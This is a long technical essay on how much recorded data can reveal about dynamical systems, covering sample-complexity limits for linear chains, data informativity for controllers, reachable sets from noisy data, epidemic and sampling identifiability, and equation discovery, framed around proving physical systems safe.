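No single link is especially weak, but the signal shrinks at each one. In a chain of twenty states, holding x₂₀ at 1 makes x₁₉ settle at 1/3, x₁₈ at 1/9 and x₂ at about 2.6 billionths. If the chain starts at rest, no sequence of x₂₀ values between −1 and 1 can move x₂ further than this. The learner must estimate how strongly x₂ affects x₁ while x₁ also receives noise of variance 1.

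To turn this into a proof, Tsiamis and Pappas compare the chain with a second one that is identical except that the effect of x₂ on x₁ is ρ + 2ε. No estimate can be closer than ε to both values, so an algorithm that reliably estimates the effect to within ε on either chain can also tell the two apart. The recordings differ only in how x₁ responds to x₂, and they measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when two probability distributions are easier to tell apart from data. Each sample adds on average 2ε² times the variance of x₂ to the divergence. The total must reach log(1/(3δ)) before any algorithm can keep its probability of error below δ on both chains. Since the variance of x₂ is at most 4^(2−n)/3, the required number of samples grows exponentially with n.

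With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,600 samples for five states, 1.6 million for ten and 1.7 trillion for twenty. At a thousand samples per second, collecting 1.7 trillion would take 54 years. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the proof requires ε to be at most 1/(16(n+1)), or about 0.003 for twenty states, to guarantee that the second chain is also robustly controllable. When ε = 0.1, the two chains are still as hard to distinguish as the formula indicates, but the proof does not show that both belong to the class. At the limit of ε for twenty states, the formula gives 1.9 quadrillion samples. The value δ = 0.05 is within the proved range, which extends to at least 1/9.

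The theorem describes the worst system in the class, and many other systems with twenty states are easy to learn. It also concerns the accuracy of a coefficient, which may matter little for prediction. In the chain with twenty states, x₂ typically moves by less than a billionth of a unit, so an error of 0.1 in its effect on x₁ is negligible compared with the noise and hardly affects a claim about x₁ in ordinary operation. But if a fault displaces x₂ by ten units, the same error shifts the next prediction of x₁ by one unit. Unlike in the heater's case, more data of the same kind would eventually correct the coefficient, though perhaps not within the life of the machine.

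### Stronger inputs or more of them

The engineer can use stronger inputs instead of more samples. Tsiamis and Pappas note that if a random input replaces the noise at the far end, a polynomial number of samples is enough, provided the input's energy may grow exponentially with the number of states. But to move x₂ by one unit in the chain with twenty states, the input would have to drive x₂₀ to at least 387 million units. Few real machines could withstand that, and it would probably violate the safety specification under test.

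Adding inputs elsewhere is usually more practical. The controllability index is the number of steps that inputs and noise need to influence every state. It is 1 when they reach all states directly and 19 for the chain with twenty states. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that, for robustly controllable systems, least squares needs a number of samples that is at most exponential in this index and polynomial in the other system parameters. When the index is small, the number of samples stays polynomial even for systems with many states, because the smallest singular value of the Gramian can shrink exponentially only with the index.

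In another simulation, each state in a chain keeps half its value and receives the full value of the next state. With an input at one end only, the number of samples needed for an average error below 0.005 appeared to grow exponentially with the chain's length. Adding a second input halfway along did not change this pattern, since the index still grew with the length. With an input at every second state, the index was 2 and the number of samples grew slowly. But a large index does not always make learning hard. When each state kept its full value, chains of up to nine states needed only slightly more samples for each added state. Beyond nine, the calculation became numerically unreliable. The simulations do not establish whether the first pattern is exponential and the second polynomial.

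### Sharper bounds and known structure

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that some systems need far less data than earlier bounds suggest. Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*, bound the squared error summed over all entries of A. Earlier bounds in effect treat every direction as being as hard to learn as the least excited one. Zhou and Tu instead add up a contribution from each direction, proportional to the reciprocal of its variance. In one of their examples, the noise is equally strong in all states, but the variance of the i-th state is i² times the noise variance. The earlier bound is then too large by a factor proportional to the number of states. Their theorems don't cover the difficult chain, because they require noise that reaches every state. Even if they did cover it, the reciprocal of the tiny variance of x₂ would dominate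 the sum.

For symmetric systems whose states are all observed, Vu and colleagues give a guarantee in which the required number of observations grows much more slowly with system size. If deviations shrink by at least half at each step and the noise variance is 1, their guarantee requires about 7 million observations to learn every entry of a 100-state system to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, and about 11 million for a 10,000-state system. A verifier has to use this result with care because small errors in single entries can add up. If all 10,000 entries in a row are off by 0.1 and all states are displaced by one unit, the next prediction may be off by 1,000 units.

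A safety proof needs a bound that the engineer can calculate without knowing the system. The sample bounds above depend on the unknown Gramian, so they can't provide one directly. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2026) calculates error bounds from the recorded data and a known limit on the noise. Its bound on the one-step error holds with a chosen probability for all states and inputs at once, and is larger in directions that the data covers poorly. The largest value of this bound over a bounded region can serve as the ζ that limits the error over many steps. The bound remains valid if a controller was running during the recording, but it is infinite for a model with unknown a and b if the input was always the same multiple of the state, as with the heater.

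Simpson and colleagues also show how much physical knowledge can help. They simulated five temperatures in a row, each of which moves towards its neighbour's temperature by one unknown fraction and towards the outside temperature by another. A learner who ignores this structure has to estimate 35 matrix entries, while one who uses it estimates only the two fractions. On the same data, the second learner's guaranteed one-step error was about a hundred times smaller.

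The same kind of knowledge would make the difficult chain easy to learn. If the engineer knows that all its links have the same strength, she can measure the links near the far end, where the states move visibly, and apply the result to the effect of x₂ on x₁. However, she cannot confirm from the recordings that this last link is as strong as the others, so a safety proof that relies on this assumption needs a physical justification for it.

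## Proving safety when many systems fit the data

For the chain of twenty states, measuring every coefficient could take longer than the machine lasts. An engineer who needs a guarantee can instead try to prove it for every system that fits the data. Control theorists call this approach data informativity. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) defines data as informative for a property if every system in the compatible set has that property. The true system belongs to the set, so it has the property too, even if nobody can tell which member it is. Unlike the Bayesian caution in some proposals for guaranteed safe AI, this rule does not depend on how probable each system is.

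Earlier work on designing controllers directly from data required persistently exciting inputs, which would have let the engineer identify the system anyway. The 2019 paper examines when less informative data are enough, for linear systems with noise-free measurements of the whole state.

The heater's records fit every pair (a, b) with a = 0.5 + 0.8b. Under the controller u = −kx, the next deviation is the present one multiplied by (0.5 + (0.8 − k)b). The heater is stable, meaning that every deviation dies out, if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

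| Controller | Factor per step | Stable if |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.8x | 0.5 | always |
| u = −0.9x | 0.5 − 0.1b | b is between −5 and 15 |
| off | 0.5 + 0.8b | b is between −1.875 and 0.625 |

The records alone prove stability only for u = −0.8x. For u = −0.9x the engineer also needs a bound on b, but a very loose one is enough. If a data sheet gives b as between 0.5 and 1, the heater is stable under u = −kx for every k between 0.3 and 2.3. The same data sheet doesn't prove stability with the control off, because b could be more than 0.625.

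### Whether control is possible at all

A system is stabilisable if some feedback controller makes it stable. This is a weaker property than controllability. Let the columns of X₋ be all the recorded states except the last, let the columns of X₊ be all except the first, and let n be the number of state variables. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that the data are informative for controllability exactly when

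rank(X₊ − λX₋) = n for every complex number λ.

For stabilisability, the condition only has to hold when |λ| is at least 1. In both cases, a computer can test the condition by checking finitely many values of λ.

If the rank falls below n at some λ, then some weighted sum of the states was multiplied by λ at every recorded step. The data are then compatible with a system in which the inputs have no effect on that sum. If |λ| is below 1, the sum decays to zero on its own, so it does not prevent stabilisation.

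In the heater's records, the deviation from the target temperature is multiplied by 0.5 at every step, so the controllability test fails at λ = 0.5. It fails because the records also fit a system with a = 0.5 and b = 0, in which the heating element has burned out and the room returns to its target temperature on its own. The stabilisability test succeeds because 0.5 is below 1.

Data can also prove controllability without identifying the system. Suppose that a system with two states starts at rest and receives one pulse of input. The first state moves by one unit. One step later, it is back at zero and the second state has moved by one unit. These two transitions do not determine two of the six coefficients in A and B, because the recording ends before the second state can affect anything. But the system is controllable whatever those two coefficients are, because the input can move the first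 state and, through it, the second.

An engineer can know that a system is stabilisable without knowing which controller will stabilise it. Suppose a one-state system, x⁺ = ax + bu, starts at zero, and an input of 1 moves it to 1. The data determine that b = 1 but leave a undetermined. Every system compatible with the data is stabilisable, but with u = Kx, the system with a = 1 needs K between −2 and 0, while the system with a = −1 needs K between 0 and 2. No single K stabilises both, and the engineer can't tell from the data which system she has.

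### One controller for every compatible system

Let the columns of U₋ be the recorded inputs. A single controller stabilises every compatible system exactly when there is a matrix V such that X₋V is the identity and X₊V is stable. The controller is then u = U₋V·x. The matrix V combines recorded transitions to give the controlled system's next state from any state x, which is X₊V·x. Since X₊V depends only on the records, it is the same for every compatible system.

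In an example from the paper, a system with two states goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.25, 1), with an input of −1 both times. The data again leave two coefficients undetermined. Without control, the true system is unstable because its first state grows by half at each step. Yet u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ gives every compatible system the same stable behaviour, because the two undetermined coefficients cancel. As with u = −0.8x for the heater, the recorded inputs are the ones this controller would have produced.

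Such a cancellation is necessary. With noise-free data, the compatible set is either a single system or a line, plane or larger flat set that extends to infinity. If moving along the line changed the behaviour of the controlled system, moving far enough would make it unstable. This is why u = −0.8x is the only controller for the heater that needs no bound on b. As van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) state in their later survey, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, a controller that provably works for the whole set therefore turns all its members into the same closed-loop system. The data must identify this closed-loop system, even if they don't identify the original one.

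To show that a system is stable without control, the data must determine A, because if more than one A fit the data, at least one of the systems that fit would be unstable. The data need not determine B. If the engineer had recorded the heater only with its control off, she would know a and could tell whether the heater is stable without knowing anything about b.

Optimal control requires more informative data. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted total of squared deviations and squared inputs. The 2019 paper proves that data can show that one controller is optimal for every compatible system only if they identify the system, except in a degenerate case where the best controller does nothing. For example, if a squared degree of deviation and a squared unit of power have equal weight, the best controller is about u = −0.62x for the heater with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but about u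 = −0.89x for the one with a = 1.3 and b = 1. The theorem assumes that inputs have positive weight. The need to identify the system therefore doesn't apply to the controller that Vignola and colleagues studied, which cancels each deviation in one step, because its objective gives power no weight.

### Reachable sets from noisy records

A stable system may still enter an unsafe region before it settles. If the controlled two-state system above starts at (1, 1), its second state rises to 1.5 before it decays to zero. To prove that a state never exceeds a limit, an engineer needs reachable sets, and with real sensors she has to compute them from noisy data.

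In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021) compute reachable sets without choosing a single model. They first construct a set that contains every system that could have produced the data, given a bound on the noise. They then apply all of these systems at each step to obtain an over-approximation of each true reachable set.

For the heater, suppose a disturbance of at most 0.1 degrees acts at each step. The engineer records one transition from 5 to 2.5 degrees with u = −4, and another from 5 to 3.5 degrees with u = −2. The first implies that 5a − 4b lies between 2.4 and 2.6, and the second that 5a − 2b lies between 3.4 and 3.6. The compatible pairs form a small parallelogram around a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, in which a ranges from 0.84 to 0.96 and b from 0.4 to 0.6. With the control off and a starting deviation of at most one degree, the computed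 bound on the deviation is 1.5 degrees after ten steps and never reaches 2.5 degrees. If a is actually 0.9, the true deviation never exceeds one degree.

These data prove that the heater is stable without control, although they don't determine a. Such a proof was impossible with noise-free data, because any compatible set with more than one value of a also contained arbitrarily large values. Here, two different inputs and a limit on the disturbance make the set bounded, so the proof only requires every value of a in the set to be below 1.

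The parallelogram is a simple case of a matrix zonotope, the set of matrices formed by adding fixed matrices, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1, to a central matrix. Adding two zonotopes takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states, while for general polytopes it can grow exponentially. With more transitions than unknowns, a plain matrix zonotope may include systems that could not have produced the data. Alanwar and colleagues introduce a constrained version that gives tighter sets but takes longer to compute. The constrained version can also include prior knowledge, such as limits on single coefficients or that two states don't affect each other. They extend the method to polynomial systems and to other nonlinear systems that satisfy a Lipschitz condition.

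Engineers can design controllers from noisy data in a similar way. The survey by van Waarde and colleagues assumes a limit on the total energy of the noise during the recording. It gives an exact test for whether one controller and one Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at each step, work for every compatible system. The size of the calculation doesn't depend on the number of samples. If the heater always ran with u = −0.8x, the test can't succeed for any other controller, because even with the noise bound the compatible set is unbounded in the direction that the inputs never explored.

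### Prior knowledge and inconclusive data

When some systems compatible with the data have a property and others lack it, the data do not show whether the true system has it. In *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this case from one in which no compatible system has the property. They call data strongly informative if every compatible system has the property and weakly informative if at least one does. If none does, the true system lacks the property, and further experiments on it can't change that. In one of their examples, three coefficients of a three-state system remain unknown, but every compatible system is uncontrollable and none is stable.

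Zhang and colleagues show that either no compatible system is controllable or almost all are, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume within the set. They regard this as perhaps the most meaningful assessment available before more data arrive. A safety proof can't rely on it, because the real system may be one of the exceptions. Among the compatible heaters, only the one with b = 0 is uncontrollable. It is a single point on an infinite line, but it describes a heater whose element has burned out, which happens in practice.

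Prior knowledge can turn an inconclusive result into a proof. The same paper gives the example of a pendulum balanced on a cart, with four states and one input. Three recorded transitions can't prove controllability on their own, because the test requires a rank of four and three transitions give at most three. But the engineer also knows the column of A that describes the effect of the cart's velocity, since position changes by velocity times the time step whatever the masses and the length of the rod. With this column, the three transitions prove controllability, even though the remaining coefficients are still not unique.

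Such prior knowledge can make the proof much harder to compute. If it consists of arbitrary linear equations between coefficients, deciding whether every compatible system is controllable is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues find rank tests for simpler cases, such as a known block of the matrices.

They also show that if the engineer knows which states the noise can reach but not how large it can be, and has no other prior knowledge, then no amount of data can prove that the system is controllable or stable. The data may still prove that it is not. Knowing more of the system's structure can help here too. Eising and Trentelman (2020), in *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems*, consider the case where only A is unknown, as in a network where the engineer knows which nodes have inputs and sensors but not how the nodes affect each other. Their rank tests for properties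 such as controllability can succeed even if the noise has no known limit.

### Similar systems that need different controllers

The guarantees in the examples so far needed less than full identification, but a guarantee can also need far more accuracy than ordinary identification provides. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved that the number of samples needed to learn a stabilising controller can grow exponentially with the number of states. In their example, the engineer has to learn the sign of one weak coupling, because it determines which direction the controller must push. The system is also hard to identify, because the input fades along a chain before it reaches the coupling and noise does not excite that part of the system. They left open whether the difficulty would remain if noise excited every state.

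Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that it does. Their system, with noise of equal strength added to every state, is

x₁(t+1) = r·x₁(t) + v·x₂(t) + b₁·u(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = v·xᵢ₊₁(t), for i from 2 to n − 1

xₙ(t+1) = v·u(t)

When r = 3 and v = 0.5, x₁ triples at each step unless the controller counteracts it. Zeng and colleagues prove that no controller of the form u = Kx stabilises both a system with b₁ = 0 and one with b₁ = 2/2ⁿ, which is about two millionths for twenty states. When b₁ = 0, the input affects x₁ only through the chain, which halves the signal at every link. A controller that stabilises this system therefore has to react to small deviations with enormous inputs, so even a direct effect of two millionths would matter.

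To choose a controller, the engineer must therefore tell the two systems apart. If σ_w² is the noise variance and σ_u² the limit on average input power, doing so with a failure probability of at most δ takes at least

N ≥ σ_w²/(2σ_u²) · ((r − 1)/(2v))^(2n) · log(1/(3δ))

samples. With σ_w = σ_u and δ = 0.05, this gives about 970 samples for five states, 995,000 for ten and a trillion for twenty.

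The same systems can be easy to identify by the usual standard. If b₁ is the only unknown, 10,000 samples with random inputs give an estimate of it with a standard error of about 0.01, however long the chain is. When Zeng and colleagues simulated this case with stronger inputs and other values of v, the number of samples needed to find a stabilising controller in 90% of runs still grew exponentially with the number of states.

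If we know a linear system exactly, we can always determine whether a given controller stabilises it. An approximate model is enough only if the controller tolerates the remaining error, and for these systems the tolerance shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. But for the heater under u = −0.8x, the errors in a and b can be arbitrarily large without causing harm, as long as a − 0.8b is correct.

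### When the true system is outside the set

All of these proofs assume that the true system is in the compatible set, which requires a model class that contains it. Suppose that the heater has a = 1.3 and b = 1, but can deliver at most two units of power above or below its steady level. As long as deviations stay below 2.5 degrees, the controller never reaches this limit, and the records fit the linear model perfectly. The proof then implies that u = −0.8x removes a deviation of any size, but with the real heater, a deviation of seven degrees grows to 7.1 at the next step and continues to grow.

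The noise bound also has to be right. In the example with two transitions, suppose again that a = 1.3 and b = 1, but somebody opens a window during the second transition. The temperature would have gone from 5 to 4.5 degrees above the target, but the draught lowers it to 3.5. An engineer who assumes disturbances of at most 0.1 degrees computes the same parallelogram as before and proves that the heater is stable without control, which is false. A third transition with the control off, from 5 to 6.5 degrees, would reveal the mistake, because no system in the class would fit all three transitions.

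## Different equations behind the same measurements

The heater and the chain changed in discrete steps, but physical laws usually describe continuous change, using differential equations that give the rate at which each quantity is changing at any moment. Measurements may not determine such an equation because their scale is unknown, as in an epidemic, or because the system moves between measurements, as with a rotating arm.

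### An epidemic measured on an unknown scale

The standard model of an epidemic has S susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, and I infected people. Everybody else is immune. Writing S′ and I′ for the rates of change per day, the model is

S′ = −b·S·I

I′ = b·S·I − g·I

where b measures how easily the disease spreads and g is the rate at which infected people recover. Health authorities can rarely count every infected person. They measure something roughly proportional to the number, such as viral material in wastewater, so the reading is y = k·I with k unknown. They don't know S(0), the number of susceptible people at the start, either.

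Multiply S and I by any number c, and divide b and k by c. The rate of new infections becomes (b/c)·(cS)·(cI), which is c times the old rate. Recoveries also grow by the factor c, so both equations still hold. The reading (k/c)·(cI) is the same as before. Here is an example with c = 5:

| | Smaller outbreak | Larger outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at the start | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Infected at the start | 10 | 50 |
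| b | 0.00004 | 0.000008 |
| g | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| k | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Highest reading | 772 | 772 |
| Most people infected at once | 1,544 | 7,721 |

Suppose the hospitals can cope if no more than 2,000 people are infected at once. The smaller outbreak meets this specification and the larger one violates it, but even perfect readings from the entire epidemic would not show which one occurred.

To find out what the readings do determine, let r = y′/y be their growth rate. The second equation gives r = bS − g, and differentiating this gives

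r′ = −(b/k)·y·(r + g).

The only unknowns in this equation are g and b/k, since everything else in it can be calculated from the readings. Two moments with different growth rates are enough to find both. The initial reading and growth rate then give k·I(0) and b·S(0). *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) cites a proof that nothing else can be determined, which leaves four known numbers for five unknowns. The known numbers are enough to calculate the reproduction number b·S(0)/g, the average number of people each early case infects, which is 2 in both outbreaks.

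The two models also predict different outcomes for some interventions. Suppose that 6,000 susceptible people receive a fully effective vaccine before the outbreak. In the smaller outbreak, 4,000 susceptible people remain, each case infects 0.8 others on average, and the disease dies out. In the larger one, 44,000 remain, each case infects 1.76 others on average, and about 4,900 people are infected at the peak. Vaccinating 60% of susceptible people instead would make the disease die out in both models, because the number of people vaccinated would then grow with c.

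A known absolute number can remove the ambiguity. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, study a harder version of the problem, in which the reading is an unknown increasing or decreasing function of I. They prove that g is still identifiable, that b and the function are identifiable up to the factor c, and that knowing the total population fixes c. Their definition of identifiability compares the models over all possible starting conditions, so with records of only one outbreak, the authorities would also need to know how many people were immune at the start. A town of 60,000 could have had the smaller outbreak if about 50,000 of its residents were already immune.

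Measuring new infections instead may also help. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) finds that b and g are both identifiable from an exact count, b·S·I. If testing catches only an unknown share of new infections, the same scaling makes b ambiguous again.

### Structural and practical identifiability

Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept of structural identifiability in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. Structural identifiability assumes ideal, unlimited data, whereas a parameter is practically identifiable if the available finite, noisy data determine it accurately enough.

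In the epidemic, k is not structurally identifiable. The recovery rate g is, but it is hard to estimate from early data. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate b·S(0) − g, which is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per day in the example. An outbreak with b·S(0) = 0.6 and g = 0.4 starts growing at the same rate. Its reproduction number is 1.5 instead of 2, so it eventually infects about 58% of susceptible people instead of 80%. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that the reproduction number and the final size are often poorly identified from data on the number infected. The initial growth rate and the time and height of the peak are easier to learn.

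Modellers often test identifiability with a profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at each of a range of values, refit all the others each time, and record how well the best fit explains the data. In the epidemic, the profile of k is completely flat because the other parameters can compensate for any change in it. Early in the outbreak, the profile of g has only a shallow minimum. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that the threshold for "too shallow" is a matter of choice. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) recommend profile likelihood over the classical method, which uses the Fisher information matrix. The matrix describes only how the fit changes close to the best parameters, while a profile can follow a long, curved ridge of good fits.

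Profiles also work for models that combine known equations with a neural network. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) refits the network's weights together with the other parameters at each step. It checks the learned function by comparing networks trained from different random starting weights. If the networks learn different functions, the function has not been identified. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has been, since networks trained in the same way may share a bias that the data do not support.

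### Tight predictions from loose parameters

Models in cell biology often have dozens of unknown reaction rates, and many modellers no longer try to determine them all. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changes when several parameters change together. In every model, some combinations of parameters, called stiff, strongly affected the behaviour, while others, called sloppy, could change greatly with almost no effect. In all but one model, the sloppiest combination had to change over a thousand times as much as the stiffest, on a logarithmic scale, to have the same effect.

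One of these models describes the signals that make cells grow and has 48 parameters. Its original developers fitted it to 68 data points, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still gave usefully precise predictions of the effects of interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were precise because they depended mainly on the stiff combinations of parameters, which the fit had determined. Gutenkunst's group concludes that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters. Measuring the parameters one by one would be a poor substitute, because a large error in a single one can spoil a prediction. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* adds that if a model is only approximate, trying to determine its marginal parameters precisely can make it less accurate.

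This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every parameter be identified before a model is used. A safety engineer can accept it if the specification depends only on combinations of parameters that the data determine, as with the heater under its usual controller. But specifications often depend on combinations that the data don't determine. Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023), in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, simulated a chain of four biochemical reactions with nine unknown parameters and fitted a model to measurements of the last step only. The model accurately predicted how that step would respond to very different stimulation, even after a tenfold change in any one parameter. But its predictions for the three unmeasured steps were too vague to support a safety limit on any of them.

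An intervention can also make a sloppy parameter combination important, as the vaccinations did in the epidemic. *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* warns that a non-identifiable model may predict well near the conditions it was calibrated under but fail when a reaction is blocked or the initial conditions change. Safety claims are often about such changes.

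In these cases the engineer can at least see that the predictions vary widely. The engineer gets no such warning if the form of the model is wrong. When Grabowski and colleagues fitted a chain of two reactions to data from a chain of four, the model's predictions were wrong but its uncertainty bands stayed narrow. Even with the right form, their bands covered only 80% of the plausible predictions at each moment, while a proof has to cover every model in the compatible set.

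### An arm that moves between samples

Suppose now that a sensor measures the whole state exactly, but only once a second. A robot arm rotates at constant speed for three seconds, and the readings are 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm may have turned at 30 degrees per second, or at 390 degrees per second, making an extra full turn between readings. At the slower speed, it never reaches a person standing at 180 degrees, but at the faster speed it sweeps through that position after 0.46 seconds and twice more before it stops.

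Both models predict every reading perfectly. A verifier that calculates reachable sets only for whole seconds would declare both arms safe, so checking a specification about all moments requires a model of the motion between readings. More readings at whole seconds cannot provide that model, because they fit any number of full turns between readings.

The same ambiguity affects every linear system x′ = A·x that oscillates, meaning that A has complex eigenvalues. Data sampled every h seconds determine the transition matrix M = e^(hA), which maps each sampled state to the next. Finding A requires taking the logarithm of M, but M has infinitely many logarithms. Adding 2πi/h to one eigenvalue of A and subtracting it from its complex conjugate leaves M unchanged, just as a hidden full turn leaves the arm's readings unchanged. *System Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (Yue, Thunberg and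 colleagues, 2016) shows that the principal logarithm, the one with the slowest oscillations, gives the correct A if the imaginary parts of all eigenvalues of A lie between −π/h and π/h. For the arm, this means a speed below 180 degrees per second. If the motor's data sheet gives a maximum of 100 degrees per second, the arm must be the slow one.

Sampling at a second rate can also help. After 1.5 seconds, the slow arm is at 45 degrees and the fast one is at 225. Yue's group states that any second interval will expose a wrong logarithm unless it is a whole multiple of the first. But an arm turning at 750 degrees per second is also at 45 degrees after 1.5 seconds, so that condition isn't quite enough. If the ratio of the two intervals is irrational, such as √2, exact readings rule out every wrong speed.

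### Searching through the logarithms

Physical constraints can exclude most of the logarithms, but finding one that satisfies them may be hard. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, study systems that jump at random between finitely many states, such as a machine that can be working, worn or broken. A complete snapshot of such a system is a matrix E that gives the probability of getting from any state to any other in one unit of time. Further measurements at that time would add no information.

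The equation behind the snapshot is a generator, a matrix L with E = e^L. Its off-diagonal entries are the rates of jumping from one state to another, so they can't be negative, and each column must sum to zero so that the probabilities always add up to one. The candidates have the form

L = L₀ + m₁·A₁ + m₂·A₂ + …

where E determines the matrices L₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and each m is a whole number, like the arm's number of hidden turns. The task is to find whole numbers that leave no jump rate negative.

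Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf prove that this is hard by turning a logical puzzle into a snapshot. The puzzle, 1-in-3-SAT, has variables that can be true or false and clauses that name three variables each. A solution makes exactly one variable in each clause true. In the snapshot, each variable corresponds to one whole number m, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The authors choose the matrices so that certain jump rates are non-negative only if

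−1/2 ≤ m ≤ 7/6 for each variable, and 1/2 ≤ mᵢ + mⱼ + mₖ ≤ 3/2 for each clause.

Since the m's are whole numbers, the first condition allows only 0 and 1, and the second allows exactly one 1 in each clause. Large positive constants keep all the other jump rates from becoming negative. The snapshot therefore has a valid generator exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient method for finding generators would also solve the puzzle efficiently. Small measurement errors do not change the answer, and the accuracy required grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. A similar construction works for quantum systems.

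1-in-3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and would prove that P equals NP. Finding a generator is therefore intractable in the worst case if P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. The result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that the closely related problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. An AI system at OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness proof still holds, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without running in polynomial time.

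Cubitt and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable however much data one collects. Their construction allows any number of snapshots, but only at whole multiples of a common interval, because snapshots at other times would distinguish the candidates, as they did for the arm. The difficulty also disappears if the engineer knows she samples fast enough for the principal logarithm to be correct, since she then has only one candidate to check. For a small system, she can also feasibly try every candidate. If the specification concerns only the snapshot times, she can work with E and needs no generator. A claim about the times in between is harder to verify because it must hold for every valid generator, and finding one does not rule out others.

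### When the form of the equation is unknown

In the epidemic and arm examples, the form of the equations was known. Equation-discovery methods have to find the form as well, often by combining simple terms until a formula reproduces the data. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case in which two very different equations reproduce the same data. A single wave that keeps its shape solves both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which models waves in shallow water, and a simpler equation in which everything moves at one fixed speed. For a wave twice as high, the first equation predicts twice the speed and the second predicts no change, so a warning based on the second would come too late.

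Their test for uniqueness applies to classes of functions that contain the sums and differences of their members. Suppose that a function F in the class fits the data. If some function H in the class is zero at every recorded point but not everywhere, then F + H fits equally well. If there is no such H, F is the only function in the class that fits. For linear equations, the recorded quantities must therefore be linearly independent, and the heater's temperature and power were not. If F can be any continuous function, the records must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which no real experiment achieves. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) develops versions of such tests for noisy data, and one possible result is that there is too much noise to decide.

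Conserved quantities are a common source of ambiguity. A frictionless weight on a spring, in suitable units, obeys x′ = v and v′ = −x, where x is its position and v its velocity. If it starts one unit from rest, x² + v² equals 1 forever. The records then also fit

v′ = −x + (x² + v² − 1)·v,

because the added term is always zero. Started from 1.1 units, the real weight keeps swinging by 1.1 units, while in the second model the swings grow without limit. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that such ambiguity is unavoidable for any system with a smooth conserved quantity, even if the equation must belong to the analytic functions, the very smooth class that includes polynomials, sines and exponentials. A finite number of recordings does not remove it, since the added term can be zero on all of them. Knowing the conservation law beforehand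 can.

Chaotic systems are easier to discover from data because a single trajectory explores so much of the available space. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that one long trajectory of the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, determines its equations among all analytic ones. They also observe that the systems easiest to discover are often the hardest to control. Engineers usually design machines to repeat regular motions, so ordinary operating records are likely to be less informative. Even for chaotic systems, the error bound that Shumaylov and colleagues give for noisy data averages over the states the system visits, so it can't support a proof about every state. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a verifier needs, the worst-case separation between the solutions of two equations over a given set of starting points.

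*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that an earlier result, that almost every linear system x′ = A·x can be identified from a single noise-free trajectory, does not hold for sparse systems. In a sparse system, most variables do not affect each other, so most entries of A are zero. Suppose two variables stay at 1 and 2 forever because nothing affects them. A third variable that responds to them with coefficients 3 and 0 behaves exactly as it would with coefficients 1 and 1. For a system of ten variables in which each entry of A is zero with probability 0.8, the paper's formula gives at least a 29% chance that no single trajectory can identify the system.

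Large random systems have a sharp threshold for identification, which almost certainly fails if each variable depends on average on clearly fewer than ln(n) others, where n is the number of variables. A gene network of the black cottonwood tree, with 1,690 genes, has about five connections per gene, below the threshold of about seven. Casolo and colleagues also tested two popular learning methods on simulated data and kept only the models that reproduced the trajectories well. These models were still wrong about which variables affect which, and generally more so in sparse systems. Such errors matter when someone blocks or changes a variable. The remedy is to record the system from several starting points, if the engineer can choose them.

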